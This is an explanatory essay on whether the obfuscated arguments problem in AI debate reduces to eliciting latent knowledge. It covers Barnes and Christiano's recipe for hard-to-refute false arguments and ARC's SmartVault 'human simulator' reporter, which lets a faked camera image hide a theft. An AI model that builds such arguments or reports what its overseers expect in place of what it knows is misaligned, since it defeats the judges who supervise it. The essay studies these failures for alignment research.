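# Does the obfuscated arguments problem reduce AI debate to eliciting latent knowledge?

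## Debate, obfuscated arguments and eliciting latent knowledge

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check unaided. Two systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, whose verdict determines the rewards used to train both. The judge relies on each system to expose the other's errors. In 2020, after watching people debate, researchers at OpenAI described a weakness in this method called the obfuscated arguments problem. A debater can defend a false answer with an argument whose mistake neither side can find. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the report. Some people conclude that the weakness turns debate into a version of ELK, since a judge who never sees the flaw seems to have to rely on the debaters' own reports of what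 they believe.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two debaters. Both see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge decides which of them said the most that was true and useful. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which copies of a model play each other many thousands of times, as AlphaZero did to learn Go. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate. The proposal rests on a claim that Irving and his colleagues call empirical: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

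Irving and colleagues' running example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no argument left that would change the judge's mind. It never covers beaches, prices or the weather in February, although all of these are relevant. All the possible points and counterpoints form a tree far too large to show to anyone, and the debate follows a single path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to a game of Go. A novice cannot tell whether an opening move was good, but can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players, and that score is evidence about the opening.

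A second example, about counting prime numbers, shows more exactly what the judge relies on. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below 2<sup>40</sup>, which is about 1.1 trillion. Alice states a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which together fix the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, Bob again names a false part, and after 40 rounds the dispute is about one number. The judge does some addition and tests whether that one number, out of about a trillion, is prime. The smaller claims into which a debater splits an argument are called subclaims, and a subclaim small enough for the judge to decide directly, such as whether that last number is prime, is called a leaf.

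The judge can learn something about the whole count from that one leaf only if Bob chose well at every round. If he had once pointed to a half that Alice had counted correctly, the rest of the debate would have been about a true subclaim, and Alice would have won with a false total. Beth Barnes, who later ran debate experiments at OpenAI, made the same point in an April 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. She said the "magic" of the mechanism lies in using the debaters' knowledge of where the mistake is, because a judge who chose the branch would only be guessing.

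The 2018 paper also includes a theorem about a judge who can do only calculations whose length grows polynomially with the size of the question. Such a judge can solve problems in the class NP, those with a short checkable solution, by judging a finished answer. Debate with optimal play lets the same judge solve every problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger and that includes perfect play in any game of reasonable length. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, and it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob can then always name the false half, because he can count the primes in every sub-range himself.

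The one machine-learning experiment in "AI safety via debate" was similarly generous to the honest debater. A classifier acted as judge and saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels and the liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance. Both debaters saw the whole image and simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, so the honest one was well placed to find revealing pixels.

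### Obfuscated arguments

Human debaters have no such advantage. In late 2019 an OpenAI team had people play the game as stand-ins for AI systems that know more than their judge. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, described the work in February 2020. The team took questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, short puzzles that need little mathematics and mislead most people. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

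Free-form debates did not reliably come close, even with able judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the conversation away from the weak parts of their case. The team made the format stricter. Each side supported its position with two to four short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and one disputed objection became the subject of the next round. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest round. Dishonest debaters then turned to ambiguity. In one debate, "the iceberg" meant the ice alone in one branch of the argument and the ice together with its air bubble in another. The team responded by adding cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later rounds and so cannot tailor its answers to them. With human players, a teammate who had read only the earlier part of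 the debate could stand in for the copy.

One problem remained after these repairs. The rules treated an argument as sound if the opponent could not point out a flaw in it, but some arguments were too large for either debater to survey. Barnes and Christiano returned to this problem in *Debate update* in December 2020 and named it the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument contains a few wrong steps, enough to undermine its conclusion. It is so large that sampling its steps will probably miss them. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

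That reply is weak because a dishonest debater can also respond to a long, sound argument by insisting that it contains an error that would take too long to find. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who vouches for it, and another who says it must contain a mistake. Any step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct, even if the argument is flawed. Barnes and Christiano add the further condition that the honest debater has no way to persuade the judge that any flaw would have turned up by now.

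They illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which can show that a number is composite (not prime) without finding its factors. For example, if 91 were prime, dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13.

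The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors and supports this with two subclaims: no prime factor lies below some number X, and none lies above it. The search should run only up to the square root of the number to make the split hard to attack, since a product of two different primes has exactly one of them in that range. For 91, the square root is about 9.5, and the subclaims might be "no prime factor from 2 to 5", which is true, and "none from 6 to 9", which is false because 7 is a factor. Nobody can tell which subclaim is false for RSA-2048, and the dishonest debater picks X so that the factor seems equally likely to lie on either side.

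The honest debater knows that one subclaim is false but cannot say which. If it could, it could factor the number, because each correct answer halves the range and about 1,024 of them would identify the factor. As in the argument about counting primes, repeated halving leads to a leaf that any judge could check, but here Bob has only ordinary computing power and cannot choose the branch.

Barnes and Christiano do not think that this particular example would defeat debate. The honest side might persuade a judge that a proof about a primality test is far easier to check than a 617-digit number is to factor, so a failure to point out errors is stronger evidence that there are none in the first case. They offer the example as a simplification and also give a more general recipe. A debater defending an answer picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance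 of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for the subclaim, argues that it implies the answer, and then repeats the process for each of those two arguments.

They work through the recipe in formal logic. A debater defending a false statement F chooses a statement A whose truth neither side can determine, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, because "A implies F" is false only when A is true. Splitting each claim again with fresh statements gives four claims, still with exactly one false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Twenty rounds of splitting give 1,048,576 claims, only one of them false. A judge who checks a thousand at random has about one chance in a thousand of finding it.

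The important claim for debate is that obfuscated arguments can be built in ordinary language, on ordinary subjects. "AI safety via debate" (2018) had already acknowledged that optimal play can be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano reported that they could build obfuscated arguments for all of the physics questions they had been studying, and published argument trees for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the errors without reading every node, and at the early branches they could not tell which half of the tree contained the mistake.

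The honest arguments did not look different enough to be reassuring. In the two that were partly written out, about 30 nodes covered less than half of the tree. The widest gap between the two sides' answers on any leaf was roughly 100% against 96%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a leaf before siding with the honest debater, and few lay judges can be that sure about buoyancy.

This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a small number of cases and the people who built the arguments also assessed them. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that the team had not tested this systematically. Barnes told Filan that the group had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. They had devised several such arguments, looked them over and judged that a person could become good at the strategy with practice. She was still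 pessimistic, and thought that debate would need some further component to draw out everything a model knows.

If the finding holds, debate is much less powerful than the 2018 theorem suggested. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only arguments small enough to check almost completely, or robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong. In complexity theory terms, the class of problems debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, in which one party writes out an entire proof and a checker verifies it using some random choices. They note that for arguments of that size, two debaters could write everything down and have a model trained to imitate a human reader look for errors.

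### Credences, calibration and scoring

An honest debater who says that each half of the range has an even chance of containing the factor is stating a credence, a probability that a claim is true. Debate needed credences before anyone had worked out the obfuscation problem. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters should state their confidence in each piece of evidence when an argument combines many weak ones, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater who made it had overstated their confidence in it.

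If debaters state credences, the judge needs a way to score them, and rewarding whoever put more probability on the actual outcome does not work. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that deserves a credence of 98%. If the honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100.

A proper scoring rule removes this incentive, because a debater gets the best average score by stating the probability it actually holds. One standard rule scores a debater by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. Of 100 claims of this kind, 98 turn out true and 2 false, which gives the following scores.

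| Stated credence | Score for each true claim | Score for each false claim | Total over 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −0.0202 | −3.91 | −9.8 |
| 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.21 | −18.4 |

The exaggerator gains a little on each of the 98 true claims but loses far more on the two false ones. Barnes and Christiano adopted a rule of this type, based on the difference between the two debaters' scores, and proposed training debaters to maximise their expected score rather than their chance of winning.

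The honest debater in the table is also calibrated, meaning that of the claims it gives probability *p*, a fraction *p* are true. A calibrated debater can still be quite ignorant. In a long series of factoring disputes where the factor falls in each half of the range equally often, someone who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated but no help in finding a factor. Similarly, a debater facing the million-leaf argument would be calibrated if it gave every leaf a probability of about 99.9999%. A reader of the ball-on-a-string example made a similar observation, that the honest debater's probabilities matched those of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false and spread the doubt evenly over the parts of the argument.

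Separate credences can even hide what the honest debater knows. If the honest debater gives two subclaims 50% each, anyone who treats them as independent will infer a 25% chance that both are true, even though the debater is certain that they can't both be. Barnes and Christiano therefore let later answers depend on earlier ones. The honest debater gives the first subclaim 50%, and gives the second 0% on the assumption that the first is true. This states the disagreement correctly, but still nobody can say where the error is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a later design in which one of the two debaters only states probabilities, which is intended to overcome the obfuscation problem.

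### Eliciting latent knowledge

Barnes and Christiano described their ultimate goal as a mechanism for learning anything that a machine-learning model knows. A year later Christiano was pursuing that goal by a different route at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation he had founded. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) begins with an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. It has too many sensors and actuators for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. The AI system's central component is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The AI system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

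Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the footage. Some sequences leave the diamond safe, but others might replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond whatever happens in the room. The footage looks equally good in each case. The predictor has correctly forecast what the camera will show after the tampering, and it could hardly have done so without accounting for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. In that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone, and this is the latent knowledge that the developers want to elicit.

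The natural remedy is to attach a reporter to the predictor, a second output that uses the same internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers could train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it keeps answering truthfully in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues object that at least two quite different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that as its answer.

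| Scene | Present in training? | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe and visible | Yes | In the room | In the room |
| Clumsy theft, visible on camera | Yes | Gone | Gone |
| Theft hidden by a faked camera image | No | Gone | In the room |

The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers on every training scene, so the training data give no reason to prefer one to the other. Errors in the data would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the labellers' mistakes while the direct translator is marked down for disagreeing with them. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalties that might tip training towards translation, such as a penalty on complicated reporters, but translation may itself be complicated. If the predictor represents the room as a vast number of particles, finding "the diamond" among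 them could take a longer program than imitating a person who watches a screen. ARC's announcement of the report put this mapping between an AI system's model of the world and a human's at the core of the problem.

Christiano and colleagues do not formally define what it means for a model to know something, which is a philosophically difficult question. They restrict themselves to cases where the model seems clearly to know that its answer is wrong: the question concerns something concrete, the model understands the words, the answer is clearly wrong, and the model's own prediction depends on the fact that its answer denies. One such case is a diamond swapped for a fake in a single quick theft. They set aside less clear cases, such as a diamond whose atoms someone replaces one by one over many years.

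Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since supplied definitions in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They model the system's environment as a network of causes and effects, and call a variable latent when the people asking about it cannot observe it directly. A variable can be latent even when the people and the system receive the same data. For example, a drone's operator may be unable to interpret the raw points from its laser scanner, while the drone uses them to infer the shapes of the objects around it. They define an honest system as one that accurately reports its own beliefs about latent variables, even if those beliefs are mistaken.

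They then prove that no feedback-based training strategy can guarantee an honest system if the strategy depends only on the system's behaviour, even when all the feedback in training is correct. Such a strategy may produce a system that simulates whatever mechanism evaluates its answers, a more general version of the human simulator in the SmartVault example. The theorem does not estimate how often training would go wrong in this way, and it does not rule out strategies that also use other information, such as the model's internal calculations.

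## The case that debate depends on truthful reports of belief

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano already described the purpose of debate in terms close to ELK. They thought a key step in making AI systems safe is to ensure that models "honestly tell us everything they know". A model that recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences should also tell people about those consequences. A supervisor who knew everything the model knew could foresee a harmful result and train the model not to propose such plans.

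They also explained that rewards do not easily produce this kind of honesty, because when nobody can check an answer, almost any reward is likely to favour what sounds plausible to the supervisor over what the model believes. Such rewards could produce a model like the human simulator in the SmartVault example. Debate was the proposed remedy, but if it reduces to ELK, the remedy is circular, because developers would need honest reports from the debaters before debate could supply any.

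### The premises

No single text sets out the whole argument. Most of its parts come from Barnes and Christiano's post and the discussion below it, and the last comes from ARC's description of ELK a year later. In its strongest form, the argument has six premises.

1. The judge can reliably reject a large argument for a false conclusion only if a debater locates a flaw in it.
2. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can locate the flaw.
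3. To the judge, a debate about an obfuscated argument looks the same as a debate about a long, sound argument whose opponent insists that it contains a hidden flaw.
4. The two debates do differ in what the debaters privately believe, both about the conclusion and about whether they would have found a flaw if there were one.
5. The judge cannot check what the debaters report about these beliefs.
6. Getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the report is ELK.

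The conclusion is that debate can settle questions of this kind only if its developers have solved ELK.

An honest debater has to locate a flaw because, under the rules of the game, it wins by leading the judge to a false leaf. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes how a dishonest debater could exploit this by forcing an honest opponent to solve a computationally intractable problem in order to win.

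Some large arguments avoid this difficulty because a judge can test them with random checks. Suppose a conclusion could be false only if at least a tenth of the steps supporting it were wrong. If it were false, a judge who checked 44 steps at random would have a 99% chance of finding a wrong one. The case for a reduction to ELK concerns fragile arguments, whose conclusions could be false even if only one step were wrong.

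A judge could also reject every argument that is both large and fragile. This would exclude every obfuscated argument, but it would also exclude long arguments that are sound. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about that later design, Barnes confirmed that the original problem was to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones. She had not denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring both.

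### Two arguments that differ in one leaf

The similarity between the two debates follows from the formal-logic recipe in Barnes and Christiano's post. To defend a claim P, a debater picks a statement B that neither side can evaluate and that has an even chance of being true, then replaces P with two subclaims: "B implies P", and "if B implies P, then P". Anyone who accepts both must accept P. The table shows whether each subclaim is true in the four possible cases.

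| P | B | "B implies P" | "If B implies P, then P" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| True | False | True | True |
| False | True | False | True |
| False | False | True | False |

If P is true, both subclaims are true. If P is false, exactly one of them is false, and B determines which. Neither debater can evaluate B, so neither can tell which subclaim to attack.

The debater then splits each subclaim in the same way, using a new statement for each. A true subclaim again produces two true ones, and a false subclaim produces one true and one false, so the number of false claims stays the same at every level. An argument for a false conclusion ends in exactly one false leaf, and an argument for a true conclusion ends in none. The simpler split described earlier, into "A" and "A implies F", gives the same result when the conclusion F is false.

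Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 leaves. To trace the false one from the top, a debater would need to know whether ten of the added statements are true, one at each level. If each is as unpredictable as a coin toss, every leaf is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance, or about 99.9%, of being true.

The recipe also works for true claims, so it can produce two debates in which the judge hears the same speeches. In the first, Alice defends a false claim and Bob is honest. Bob knows that the claim is false, but all he can say about the argument is that each leaf is 99.9% likely to be true and that exactly one is false. In the second, Alice defends a true claim and Bob is dishonest. He can say the same about every leaf, and he can copy anything the honest Bob would say about how the leaves depend on each other. A judge who accepted every such argument that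 survived would soon accept contradictions, since Alice can use the recipe to defend a claim and its denial equally well.

Failing to find a flaw is some evidence that an argument is sound, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose the argument seems equally likely at the start to be sound or flawed, and let *q* be the chance that the search would have found a flaw by now if there were one. A sound argument always survives the search and a flawed one survives with probability 1 − *q*, so if no flaw turns up, the probability that the argument is sound is 1/(2 − *q*). For a judge who checks leaves at random, *q* is the fraction of leaves checked.

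| Leaves checked, out of 1,024 | *q* | Probability that the argument is sound if no checked leaf is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50.02% |
| 100 | 9.8% | 52.6% |
| 512 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 911 | 89.0% | 90.1% |

The judge has to check almost nine-tenths of the argument to be 90% sure of it. If Alice had split her claims 40 times instead of ten, the judge would have to check about 977 billion leaves.

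Scoring the debaters' credences does little to help the judge in any single debate. Suppose Alice's false argument has 1,024 leaves, one of which is false. She gives every leaf a credence of 99.99%, and Bob gives each one 99.9%. Under the logarithmic rule, Bob scores higher on average because Alice loses heavily on the false leaf. But if each debate ends at a random leaf, Alice scores higher in 1,023 debates out of 1,024. With a trillion leaves, the false one might never come up in training.

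The construction is incomplete as a model of debate because it doesn't show how a judge could decide a leaf, since every leaf is a compound of statements that nobody can evaluate. In the factoring argument, a judge can decide each leaf, because anyone can test a short range of numbers by division. The only difficulty is that there are too many ranges. Two debaters could read through 1,024 checkable leaves, so a dishonest debater also needs an argument larger than the opponent can search.

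Real arguments also have content that might reveal which ones are obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano considered two possible signs. The first is that a dishonest argument does not reflect how the debater actually reached its view, but an honest expert who relies on intuition and shortcuts must also build a separate argument for a lay judge. The second is that obfuscated arguments are long and a single error can invalidate them, but this is also true of many honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano add that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

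The likeness does not hold when the honest argument is short. A reader of the post asked why the judge in the factoring example could not check every step of the honest argument. If the proof is of ordinary length, the judge can do so and settle the debate. The third premise therefore applies only to questions whose true answers also need arguments too large to check. The 2020 team's physics arguments suggest that such questions exist but do not show how common they are.

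### What the debaters know and the judge cannot check

The judge would not have to read most of the argument if *q* were high for some other reason. A debater with the right concepts might recognise a false step almost wherever it occurred. Suppose an honest opponent would find an existing flaw 99% of the time. If it finds none, a judge who gave the argument a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to 99%, whether the argument has a thousand leaves or a trillion. An argument is scrutable to a model if the model could find a flaw in it if there were one.

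Barnes and Christiano use this idea to say when obfuscation is a serious problem. The model must have learned concepts or instincts that let it answer a question quickly. Its opponent must be able to build an argument so different in structure from those concepts that they don't help the model find the flaw. Finally, either every argument that people could follow is inscrutable to the model, or some are scrutable but the model cannot convince the judge that they are. In the first case, an honest debater has nothing better to offer than a dishonest one.

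The case for a reduction to ELK is clearest when a scrutable argument exists and the judge cannot recognise it as scrutable. An honest debater then has a good argument and good reason to trust it, but the judge has only the debater's word that this trust is justified. A dishonest debater can give the same assurance about an argument that neither side could search for flaws. Whether the judge should believe the conclusion depends on whether *q* is 99% or near zero, and the judge cannot observe *q* directly.

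An honest debater might know that its opponent would have found any flaw in an argument, yet be unable to explain why. Barnes and Christiano give the example of an intuition that comes from having seen many similar cases. In the discussion below the post, a reader suggested a further debate about whether the dishonest side's argument was obfuscated. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted that the honest side could always justify its suspicion. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will turn messy and another will stay clean, but have no argument that a lay judge could assess. The team also pointed out that an obfuscated argument can succeed even when the opposing expert finds it suspicious, if the expert cannot explain the suspicion to the judge.

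Developers could ask the debaters what they believe and train them to answer truthfully, but this raises the same problem as the SmartVault, with the debate transcript in place of the camera footage. Developers would have to train on arguments that judges can check. On those arguments, a debater that reports its own belief may give the same answers as one that predicts what a careful judge would conclude from the transcript. Their answers would differ on an obfuscated argument, where the debater knows that the conclusion is false and a careful judge does not.

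One of the two beliefs in the fourth premise fits ARC's problem better than the other. Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to concrete facts about the outside world and set aside claims about what an AI system is trying to do or whether it is lying. Whether a debated conclusion is true is often such a fact, as with a question about melting ice. The other belief, about whether the debater would have found a flaw if there had been one, concerns the debater's own abilities in a situation that may never have arisen. A sincere debater could be wrong about this, so a reporter that solved the SmartVault case might still give the judge a bad estimate of *q*. Some later proposals are attempts to measure the debater's ability to find flaws instead of asking the debater about it.

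### What debate can establish without such reports

Without some way to learn what the debaters know, debate falls back to a limit that Barnes and Christiano express as the complexity class MA. Complexity classes group problems by the resources needed to solve them or to check an answer. In the table below, a "reasonable" amount of time or memory grows polynomially with the size of the question. For a question of size 100, a polynomial amount such as 100<sup>3</sup> is a million steps, while an exponential amount such as 2<sup>100</sup> is more than a million trillion trillion.

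| Class | Problems it contains | Form of debate associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| MA | Those for which a checker can confirm a "yes" answer from one written proof in reasonable time, using random choices and accepting a small risk of error | Debaters with limited computing power write out the whole argument |
| PSPACE | Those that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes | Debaters with unlimited computing power lead the judge along one path |
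| NEXP | Those whose "yes" answers have proofs that may take exponentially long to write out and check | The same, with cross-examination added |

MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin is a wizard of unlimited ability whom King Arthur does not trust. Merlin gives Arthur a single proof, and Arthur has to check it with ordinary means.

Barnes and Christiano assumed that real debaters would have limited computing power, but hoped that a model's internal concepts would let it handle problems whose full explanation in human terms is exponentially long. The debaters would then spell out only the parts of the explanation they disagreed about. This plan works only if the honest debater can tell which part to spell out, which it cannot do when the argument is obfuscated.

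In an exchange below the post, a reader proposed that both debaters write out a detailed argument in advance, in language the judge can follow, and then quote passages from each other's text. The honest side could then point to a contradiction or an unsupported statement. The team replied that this works and is close to how they imagined running debate in practice. But it covers only arguments short enough for the debaters to write down in full, which is the same limit that MA represents.

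Even this would be useful, because the arguments a powerful model can write out may be far longer than anything a person could absorb unaided, and debate could still check them. Barnes and Christiano worry that such arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used to train the model, and that many important decisions do not rest on arguments of this size. They compare the model to a human expert, who is often justified in being 90% confident in an answer but could not write, in any reasonable time, a complete argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step. Experts use concepts that greatly shorten the reasoning, and they trust those concepts partly because of long experience.

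The MA limit is an analogy, not a theorem about every form of debate. It describes debates whose rules require someone to choose the branch containing the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* presents a protocol that, under certain stability assumptions, lets an honest debater win with about as much computing power as its opponent. If those assumptions hold for a question, the limit from the older rules need not apply to it.

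### Three meanings of "reduces to"

In computer science, problem X reduces to problem Y if any method for solving Y could also be used to solve X. For example, factoring reduces to finding which part of a range contains a factor. The statement that debate reduces to ELK can therefore mean that a solution to ELK would be enough to make debate work. People may also mean that debate cannot work without a solution to ELK, or that a solution would make debate unnecessary. These three claims need different premises.

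**A solution to ELK would be enough.** This follows mainly from the premise that the debaters' beliefs differ in the two debates. If the honest Bob believes that Alice's conclusion is false, the dishonest Bob believes that it is true, and the judge can get a truthful report of belief from each, then the judge can tell the two debates apart even though their transcripts are identical. The verdict would be only as good as the debaters' knowledge, but debate was never meant to reveal truths that neither debater knew. This claim would hold even if obfuscated arguments turned out to be rare.

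**Debate needs a solution to ELK.** This claim, which would make obfuscation so damaging to debate, uses all six premises. It depends most on the premises that the two debates' transcripts are alike and that the judge can't check the debaters' reports, because the reports would be unnecessary if any other sign separated the two debates. It also relies on an unstated assumption that no such sign can be found or created.

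Barnes and Christiano did not make that assumption. They named two ways forward for decisions that small or robust arguments cannot justify. Developers could find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find any flaws, or they could find grounds to trust what models have learned from data without verifying it case by case. The second option comes close to ELK. One approach they had in mind was "learning the prior", which searches for additions to people's picture of the world that would let them make the best predictions. Restricting the arguments does not obviously require any report of belief, but it does require a rule for recognising which arguments belong to the class, and Barnes and Christiano did not have one.

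Honest and dishonest play might also differ in how hard they are to learn. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* considers a dishonest debater who always has another convincing reply. A human judge could not then tell an honest equilibrium (a settled pattern of play) from a dishonest one. The post's preferred assumption is that convincing dishonest replies are harder to find during training, even if they always exist. If that were true, training could favour honest debaters without anyone asking them what they believe. The post gives no evidence for this assumption, and the recipe for obfuscated arguments casts doubt on it by making dishonest replies fairly easy to construct.

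Needing one true report is also different from needing a general method for getting them. In the matched pair of debates, the judge needs the answer to a single question, such as whether Bob would have found a flaw. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes described a possible protocol that would separate debates in which the debaters could identify the flawed branch from debates in which they could not. She thought it would let judges trust more of the honest arguments that are large and fragile, but would fall short of full ELK. On her account, then, progress on obfuscation is possible without a complete solution to ELK.

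**A solution to ELK would make debate superfluous where the judge can get a true report of whether a model believes the conclusion.** The judge could ask for that report at the outset and skip the debate. A true report about the debater's ability to find flaws is useful only alongside an argument that the debater has tried and failed to fault, so somebody still has to produce the argument and somebody has to attack it. Debate would also still be useful wherever arguing leads the models to an answer that neither had at the start, since a report can reveal only what a model already knows.

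Other writers have linked the two problems without claiming that debate needs a solution to ELK. A commenter on *ELK shaving* described ELK as in large part an attempt to overcome the limitations of debate and of iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a related method in which a model learns from people who have AI assistance. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, reverses the relation in its textbook, claiming that debate "should, in theory, elicit latent knowledge" because each model has an incentive to expose the other's false or misleading arguments.

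Christiano and colleagues considered that possibility and rejected it. They listed the work on obfuscated arguments among earlier studies of obstacles to debate and amplification. They then assumed, for the sake of argument, that such methods can train AI assistants to do science and describe their results honestly. They concluded that even then debate would not solve ELK in the worst case, and Christiano considered the difficulties that remain under this assumption the most severe. *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* attributes the conclusion to a single objection, that training such assistants might take far more computing power than training the system they are supposed to explain.

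## The case that eliciting latent knowledge is a larger problem than debate's

If debate could work as intended and still leave ELK unsolved, the two problems are different. On one account, they differ because a model may know things for which it has no argument a person could follow. ELK covers such knowledge, but debate works only through arguments. People were discussing this in January 2022, a few weeks after ARC published its report on ELK.

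### Short claims without short arguments

Alex Ray, who worked on aligning language models, raised the question in a collection of short notes titled *Giving Newcomb's Problem to Infosec Nerds*. Ray imagined adding two AI "barristers" to SmartVault, the imaginary system that guards a diamond. One would try to get a person to approve a proposed sequence of actions, and the other would try to get it rejected. Ray expected this contest to bring out any knowledge that was compact and "non-obfuscated", and the facts in ARC's stories seemed to be of that kind. For example, anyone who learned that a thief had put a screen in front of the camera would see at once why the plan was bad.

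Ray could think of two reasons ELK might still be harder. ARC's examples might be simple stand-ins for a problem about much more complicated knowledge. Or the barrister on the wrong side might bury a simple fact under an obfuscated argument. Ray thought a person could deal with this by disbelieving any argument they found obfuscated.

One respondent, who called the SmartVault scenarios "our examples" and so presumably worked on the report, answered that ELK does aim at obfuscated knowledge. ARC's simplified predictor is a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. Training adjusts the network until its forecasts are accurate, and it may work "just because", with no further justification anyone could give. To convince a person that the diamond is gone, a barrister would have to argue both that the network is a good explanation of reality and that it implies the diamond is gone.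 The respondent thought debate could not really handle such knowledge.

Part of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "obfuscated". Ray used it for knowledge too complicated for a person to understand, while the respondent used it for knowledge that no short argument can establish. "The diamond is gone" is a short claim that anyone can understand, but a judge who sees only faked footage cannot confirm it. If one barrister asserts it and the other denies it, the debate has reached a simple subclaim that the judge cannot decide. The judge cannot resolve this by disbelieving complicated arguments, because neither barrister has made one.

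The rest of the exchange put the point in terms of size. A full account of what happens in the vault might be exponentially long, but a person may need only a small piece of it, such as where the diamond was at noon. Ray's respondent called this a "poly-sized fragment", meaning its length grows only polynomially with the size of the question. A person can read it, but there may be no proof of comparable length that it is the correct fragment, and other equally readable fragments would lead the person to a different verdict.

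Ray then asked whether ELK would count as solved if the system supplied a fragment that led to the right verdict for an irrelevant reason. For instance, a thief might hide the theft behind a screen, and the system might get the plan rejected without revealing the theft. The answer was that the person chooses what to ask for, and the model must truthfully report any readable fragment the person knows how to request. Ray, who had assumed that the system chose the fragments, agreed that this was the point that had been missing.

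A debater who knows twenty things wrong with a plan can win by choosing whichever is easiest to prove, without telling the judge about the other nineteen. A reporter fails at ELK if it lies about even one of them, provided the question was straightforward and the model clearly knew the answer. Elsewhere in the notes, Ray called ELK "essentially a failure mode" for some approaches to factored cognition, the strategy of dividing hard questions into pieces small enough for a person to handle. Ray suspected that the failure might affect factored cognition generally.

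### Knowledge that a model cannot argue for

Barnes made a similar distinction in her June 2025 comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She wrote that the protocol she imagined for recognising scrutable arguments "wouldn't get us to full ELK", because "maybe models still know things they have no human-understandable arguments for". She cited Christiano's example of unsupervised translation as a case where a model knows something but has no compact and stable argument for it.

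Most translation systems learn from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. An unsupervised system receives a large amount of text in each language but no pairs. It can still learn to translate because people who write in different languages often write about similar things, so their texts contain similar patterns. In any language, the words for "bread" and "butter" appear near each other more often than the words for "bread" and "granite". The system looks for a mapping that lines up these patterns. It can then improve by translating sentences into the other language and back, and comparing the results with the originals.

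Suppose a judge who reads only English asks whether a foreign word means "rent" or "tax". The model may know the answer, in the sense that its translations depend on it, and still have no bilingual text to show the judge. Each passage containing the word may also provide very little evidence. If there are 10,000 independent passages, and each multiplies the odds in favour of "rent" by 1.001 on average, together they raise even odds to about 22,000 to 1. A judge who studies 100 of them will typically reach only 1.1 to 1, a probability of about 52.5%.

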